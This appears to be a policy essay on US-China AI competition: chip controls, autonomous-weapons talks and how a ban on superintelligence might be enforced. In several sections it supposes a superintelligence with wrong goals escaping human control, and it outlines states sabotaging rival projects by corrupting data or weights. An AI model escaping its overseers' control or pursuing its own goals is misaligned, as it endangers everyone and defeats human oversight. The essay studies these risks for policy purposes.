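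The United States and China each weaken their own leverage by using it. American controls give China a reason to make its own chips, and Chinese controls give the United States a reason to open mines and refineries elsewhere. Both efforts will take years.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

Other Chinese responses involved evading the restrictions. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would go. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites this case and a Reuters review of Chinese public tenders that found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities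 had investigated for over two years on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

Renting computing power is harder to classify. The Commerce Department now says its 2023 rule already prohibited it, but the rule did not mention renting. Many Chinese companies and the firms that rented to them could reasonably have thought they were following the law.

Chinese developers have also used American models to train their own through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, almost certainly did this with Western models, against their owners' terms. Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because the developer buys answers instead of hardware, though training and running the copy still takes computing power.

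China is also making its own chips, as Pakistan made its own centrifuges when suppliers refused it a plutonium plant. By late 2025 China had told its biggest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they could buy under licence. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. McGuire expected China to make about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies. The controls have slowed China without stopping it, and its best models trail American ones by months.

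### How companies resist

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to sell in China under the US rules then in force. When Washington blocked the sales in April 2025, Nvidia estimated the cost at $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and argued that American technology would stay ahead if other countries built on it. His allies add that selling chips to China weakens China's incentive to make its own. In July the US government agreed to let sales resume.

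Huang's lobbying may have mattered less to the lifting of the US ban on chip sales to China than the US need for Chinese magnets. The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* quotes him as saying of Trump, "I don't think I changed his mind." The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", as quoted in Greenbot's *U.S. clears Nvidia to resume AI chip shipments to China*. Nvidia's argument gave the government a reason for a concession it already needed to make.

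Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December. In November 2026 Huang resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Trump and his vice-president pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, which it did on 23 November. According to WSB Radio's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, the shares rose by more than 31% that day. Nvidia did not have to threaten anyone, because its leverage comes from its importance to the stock market and to American AI. But that leverage has limits, since the government had restricted the rental business that Nvidia's customers in Asia depended on a week earlier, and it blacklisted Megaspeed on the day Huang returned.

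AI developers have had less success against direct orders. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly withdrew its Mythos and Fable models after the Commerce Department demanded that it treat its newest models as export-controlled. Developers can also accept voluntary rules, which may reduce the pressure for binding ones. A White House accord of 29 September provides for internal safety controls and outside audits, but nothing in it legally compels its signatories to act (Mahmood 2026, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*).

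### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal.

When a treaty requires consensus, a military power that is ahead in these weapons can block it and lose almost nothing. Suppose such a state values its freedom of action at 10. If the other states could adopt a treaty by majority vote, it would have to join or stay out. It would stay out if that meant losing 4 in arms sales and good relations with allies, and join if it meant losing 12. Under consensus it can prevent the treaty from being adopted, so it loses nothing in either case.

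A state can also disguise its refusal through the choice of wording. When the members met in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the plan for further talks, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Israel also opposed binding rules, while about 100 countries wanted them fairly soon, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

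The decision of 21 November gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text, so the two years should produce something more definite. But the United States, Russia or any other member can object again at the end. Each can keep building the weapons in the meantime, so in Fearon's waiting contest they could hold out indefinitely.

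The opponents want the weapons, and because the rule requires their consent, they withhold it to keep others from making it awkward to refuse limits. This is neither extractive bargaining nor deterrence, since they ask for no payment and threaten nobody.

The majority could leave the forum and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as the governments behind the Mine Ban Treaty did. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. A separate treaty would make staying out less attractive, but it would not bind states that refused to sign. A weaker text that included the leading military powers might prevent more harm, if they obeyed it.

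### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI safety in 2024. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. That year the two governments also agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They planned the next exchange for November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Such a channel is easy to accept because neither side has to admit inspectors or stop building anything.

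In November they met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the meeting included this promise, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and nobody has defined what counts as a major operation. The 2026 agreements do not limit the training of powerful models or provide for inspections. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

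### Should the leader wait to bargain?

McGuire thinks serious talks should wait until the United States is further ahead. He estimated its lead in AI at eight months and argued that tighter chip controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China will accept no meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up. If China saw itself falling further behind, it might accept limits on both countries to restrain the United States, and it would fear that superior American AI would catch any cheating.

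A simple calculation shows where this argument is strong and where it is weak. Suppose that leadership in AI is worth 100 in total, and that a safety agreement would be worth a further 10 to each country. Let p be the chance that China wins the race if there is no agreement, and x the share of the 100 that China gets under one. China accepts if x + 10 ≥ 100p, and the United States accepts if 110 − x ≥ 100(1 − p). Both accept if

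100p − 10 ≤ x ≤ 100p + 10

If China has a 40% chance of winning the race, its share under an agreement can be from 30% to 50%. If tighter controls cut that chance to 10%, the range falls to between 0% and 20%, which is just as wide. A larger lead therefore gets the United States better terms without making an agreement more likely. The countries fail to agree when they judge the race differently. If China thinks its chance is 60% and the United States thinks it is 20%, China will demand at least 50% and the United States will offer no more than 30%. A larger lead would make an agreement more likely if it brought those estimates together or made cheating easier to detect.

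The policy also has drawbacks that McGuire's article leaves out. China could cut off rare earths again before the lead grew. The American atomic monopoly is a discouraging precedent, because it gave Stalin a reason to speed up his own bomb program rather than bargain. Mahmood adds that past treaties on strategic weapons either set equal limits on rivals of similar strength or came after one side had decided it could not win.

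The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended immediately testing the opening for talks and starting to discuss how the United States and China might slow AI development together. Dodge and Hochberg reject talks altogether. They expect China to cheat on any agreement, think nobody could verify one, and want the United States to deny China chips as broadly and for as long as possible. If Beijing believes Washington intends this, it has no reason to expect that accepting limits would end the chip controls.

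## Enforcing a ban on superintelligence

The agreements that the United States and China reached in 2026 leave both free to train AI models as powerful as they can make. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would end that freedom, and its advocates want it to cover every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone.

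Developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than writing them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, and nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would threaten everyone, whichever country built it. The world has lived with Indian, Pakistani, Israeli and North Korean nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

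Suppose 20 projects each have a 1% chance of building a superintelligence in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 87%. Stopping ten of them lowers it to 63%, and stopping 19 still leaves almost 10%.

Some people doubt that a superintelligence would escape control. Scher and colleagues report that expert estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction vary widely, with many around 10%. A government that thinks the chance is close to zero has little reason to accept the ban.

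### Shared fear

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments that understood the danger would need little enforcement. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. The paper argues that if these assumptions hold, racing is self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the builders lost control of a system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers, the result would be disastrous. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government.

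Their illustration gives a government these payoffs:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The government builds | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each government prefers to hold back if its rival does, and builds only if it expects the rival to build. If holding back is worth 10 when the rival also holds back and 0 when it builds, and building is worth 2 when the rival holds back and 1 when it builds, a government should hold back whenever it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. Inspection would therefore not have to be nearly perfect.

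The result depends on the 2 in the bottom row, which is low because Katzke and Futerman assume that building is dangerous even for the winner. If a government thought that building alone was worth 9, it would hold back only if it were at least 50% sure that its rival would too. If it thought building alone was worth 12, it would build whatever its rival did. Other governments that knew this would also build, since building when a rival builds is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. One government that doubts the danger can therefore start a race that all the others want to avoid.

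A government might also fear its rival's superintelligence more than its own. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will accept a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% risk of domination. It would wait only if it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%.

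Satellites could help with that, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. Katzke and Futerman also expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have no role in the economy until it succeeds, so inspecting it would reveal few other secrets. This is probably too optimistic, because the leading companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the same general models that they sell to customers. A government could hardly stop that work without restricting those products too.

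### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement depends on the United States and China being afraid enough of superintelligence to stop developing it and then make everyone else stop, including governments that are not afraid. Its main limit is on training, which developers measure by the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
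| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the cap would forbid training even that model again. People could keep using existing models.

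To police the cap, governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned training run on a group small enough to go unmonitored would be very slow.

Officials would look for hidden chips by checking sales records, satellite images and electricity use. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. The draft also bans research that would let developers train powerful AI with less computing power, since such research could gradually let them get around any fixed cap. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary.

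The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. The council could order an inspection of any suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But either government could block an inspection on its own territory, much as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each government use its own spies and satellites, and by letting any member act on credible evidence without the council's approval. Enforcement between the two governments therefore ultimately depends on each being willing to act against the other.

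The members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacking member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger was over, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

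Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, four times what the NPT requires, and send its large groups of chips abroad or disable them permanently. But a government determined to build superintelligence could simply keep its chips, much as North Korea kept its plutonium. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention stronger safeguards, such as letting the United States and China install switches that could permanently shut down each other's data centres, or putting the most important data centres in third countries.

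### Bringing in reluctant countries

Countries that stay out would do harm even if they never tried to build superintelligence. In a post defending the draft, MIRI says that researchers could move to these countries, companies from member countries could do banned work there, and local companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for inspections. Monitoring these countries would also cost money, which might discourage small countries from joining early.

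Under MIRI's proposal, members would get access to shared computing power and technical help. They would refuse to import AI services from non-members or sell non-members AI chips or chipmaking machines. The ban on sales could be powerful because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the supply of the fast memory these chips use. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the best chips, and the chips that non-members already had would wear out.

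Offering rewards also gives some countries a reason to hold out for more. MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips joins, so each of them could demand large rewards.

Another plan, unlike MIRI's draft, could start without either superpower. Middle powers would agree to block exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and to refuse AI services from them. If a country continued to develop superintelligence, they would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then embargoes, then economic isolation. The Netherlands and South Korea could also cut off goods that both superpowers want. But many middle powers depend on the United States for trade and military protection, so Washington could threaten them far more easily than they could threaten it. The plan's penalties, like other trade penalties, would also be weakest against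 a country with a huge home market.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A government could also stop a rival's project without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect voluntary halts to fail because the abilities meant to trigger them, such as hacking, are ones that armed forces want. They argue that fear of sabotage already restrains the great powers, a situation they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival that built a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. Both possibilities give the other countries reason to sabotage the project first.

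The attacker would have several increasingly dangerous options. It could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or weights, then openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling and power systems. If that failed, it could bomb the data centre and, in the extreme, threaten targets unrelated to AI. The builder would struggle to defend itself. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, could raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

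Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the deterrence argument into three claims, with China as the attacker and the United States as the builder, though the roles could be reversed. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that, if so, China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. These estimates are judgements, but they show that an argument can be plausible at each step and still probably fail.

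He also collects the main objections and the replies to them.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| China may not see the danger in time, since many influential people there doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence | Its spies can follow American projects, and progress would probably take months or years, not days |
| No clear line separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one | Uncertainty can deter too, and small early attacks would show the builder where the line is |
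| An attack could start a war between nuclear powers | The attacker would begin with cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate |
| The builder could continue in buried or scattered data centres | Moving would take years, and the attacker might corrupt the model so that its owner no longer trusted it |

The reply on detection is only partly convincing. Following a project is easier than predicting what it will produce, as Delaney himself notes.

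The lack of a clear line that would trigger an attack is a serious problem, but it may be solvable. Suppose an American project advances in small steps, each of which adds 5 percentage points to the chance that it gives the United States dominance. China would lose 100 units if that happened and 20 if it attacked. Each step adds an expected loss of only 5, so no single step justifies an attack. After the fifth step, though, the total expected loss is 25. If China considers only the latest step, it will never attack, but if it considers the total, it will attack at this point.

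The replies on escalation and on scattered data centres are hard to combine, because slow escalation lowers the risk of war but gives the builder time to move or finish its project.

The threat also has to be carefully maintained. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Delaney adds that a supporter of such deterrence might oppose the highest level of computer security, because rivals that could see into a project and disrupt it electronically would have less need to bomb it. But weaker security would also make the model easier to steal, and Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection against theft by terrorists.

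A threat to attack data centres can serve either to enforce a ban or to resist one. A coalition could use it against a country that was building in secret. That country could threaten in return to attack the coalition's data centres, which members would need for permitted AI. It could also promise severe retaliation for any sabotage, an option Delaney lists for a United States that wanted to keep racing. Under MIRI's draft, members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a holdout has made no such promise.

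### Dominance

A country far ahead in AI might be able to impose a ban on everyone else. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. The most extreme result is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

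To have that advantage over China or Russia, the leader would have to be able to fight them without suffering unacceptable harm from their nuclear weapons. It would need to find their submarines and mobile launchers, disable or destroy nearly all of them at once, and shoot down any missiles the rest launched. If a rival had 600 warheads, and the leader destroyed 95% before launch and shot down 90% of the rest, about three would reach their targets. With 99% success at both stages, there would be a 6% chance that at least one got through. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to do this, partly because governments can keep the systems that control nuclear weapons off any outside network.

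The leader would also have to gain its lead quickly. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improved military power gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene before it was too late.

A smaller lead might be enough to enforce a ban on countries without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear" dominance, which would leave nuclear deterrence intact. One example is a cyberweapon that could suddenly disable a country's power and water systems. A leader with such power could probably close a data centre in most countries, but not in China or Russia.

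To get that far, the leader would have to develop much more powerful AI while telling others not to, which is what Moscow objected to in the Baruch Plan. The leader would also risk losing control of its AI, which the ban is supposed to prevent, and if it succeeded, it might abuse its power.

### Why rivals might strike first, or ask for a share

Rivals would have reason to act before the leader pulled away. Suppose two countries divide benefits worth 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the stream is worth 10 today. The weaker country gets 0.4 a year now but expects only 0.05 once the leader dominates. A war this year would preserve its present share but lose it benefits worth 2.

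| The weaker country's choice | Value to it |
|---|---|
| Attack now | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Wait | 0.4 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.85 |
| Wait, and receive everything this year | 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 |
| Wait, with a reliable promise of 0.2 a year from next year | 0.4 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.2 |

No payment this year is enough to prevent the war. A promise of a modest share later would prevent it, but only if the weaker country believed it. This is the commitment problem again, and it is severe because a dominant country would have little to fear from breaking its word.

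The weaker country could therefore demand terms that would still protect it after the leader pulled ahead. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike to keep those weapons as leverage when they ask for superintelligence designed to refuse to crush these countries. This is extractive bargaining by the weaker side, which would trade its consent to the leader's project for protection.

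Uncertainty makes war less likely. The weaker country would attack only if it thought the chance of losing its share was above about 63%. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) relies on this to argue that the United States could usefully reassure its rivals. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Reassurance therefore only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would go to war.

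| What the leader could do | Why it might reassure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promise publicly to respect other countries' survival | It would lose its reputation by breaking the promise | A dominant country may not need a good reputation |
| Spend heavily now to show good faith | It shows how much the leader values being trusted | A leader planning to attack would pay too, to avoid a war before it was ready |
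| Deposit assets that it would lose if it attacked | Attacking would cost it something | The gains from domination could be larger than any deposit |
| Build AI that refuses to help overthrow other governments | It could not use that AI against them | Nobody can make such AI reliably, or prove that no other AI exists |

A rival also has to consider who will govern the United States in ten years, and whether power will change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough, but think several together might be. They see regular diplomacy as a way to renew promises as governments change.

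Building AI to refuse to violate any country's sovereignty is hard to reconcile with enforcement, because such an AI would also refuse to shut down a holdout's data centre. An enforcer would have to promise something narrower, such as never to overthrow a government, while keeping the right to destroy banned projects. Governments that remember Libya, where a mission to protect civilians helped to bring down the regime, may not trust that promise.

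### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Making fissile material takes special plants, and inspectors can weigh the material and find traces of it | Training takes thousands of special chips that draw a lot of power, but the same chips also run ordinary AI |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, which a country can have without making its own reactor fuel | Uses across the economy and the armed forces, with no clear boundary between safe and dangerous models |
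| Number of builders | Nine states, all working through government programmes | A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Copying | Each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium | Anyone with the file can copy the model |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium because both are hard to make and the amount available largely determines the result. The comparison works well for training, since only a few factories make the chips. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total, so an intelligence agency could track a large share of them.

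The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once someone has trained a dangerous model. South Africa could dismantle six bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium. The weights of a leading openly released model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk, and developers save many copies during training. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it had deleted every copy. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to stop anyone from building the first one, whereas the NPT has been useful despite several failures.

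AI's civilian value may be the biggest political difference between a ban on superintelligence and earlier weapons bans. Governments gave up germ weapons and gas when most of them had little use for either. To reduce the sacrifice, MIRI's draft agreement would allow existing models and specialised ones, such as those for medicine and self-driving cars. But governments and companies that expect large profits from the next general model would still have to give it up.

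### How enforcement gets harder with time

A ban that governments could enforce this year may be unenforceable in a few years. Barnett, who helped write MIRI's draft, examines in *The Closing Window* (2026) how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to.

The clearest danger is that AI will take less computing power to train. The amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, which is MIRI's cap. At the slowest rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²² operations, the level that needs no approval, after a little over four years. At the fastest rate, this would be possible in less than 14 months. Regulators could lower the caps, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers.

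Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small groups of chips, each of which might be below the limit for monitoring. Training a dangerous model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it once it exists. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a catastrophic successor. Companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, so such a model may exist well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

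Barnett rates how hard each development would be to undo.

| Difficulty of undoing it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Cheaper training methods; training or releasing a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; training across scattered sites; public dependence on AI |
| Possible | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; unwillingness to threaten violators |

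Governments could later remove most of the obstacles that stop them from agreeing today, such as their refusal of inspections, but most of the technical changes that happen while they wait are permanent. Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance which model or how many untracked chips would be too much, so governments may not notice when it becomes too late.

He therefore wants governments to prepare now, even if they have not decided on a ban. They would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip production in a few countries. Small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Companies would have to report what their models can do, and the United States and China would share the locations of their main data centres.

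These steps would be much less burdensome than a halt, but rivals may still resist them. China already sees American chip controls as an attempt to hold back its industry. It would probably see chip tracking the same way unless it covered American data centres too. American companies and the American military would then have to accept the kind of inspection that governments have often refused.
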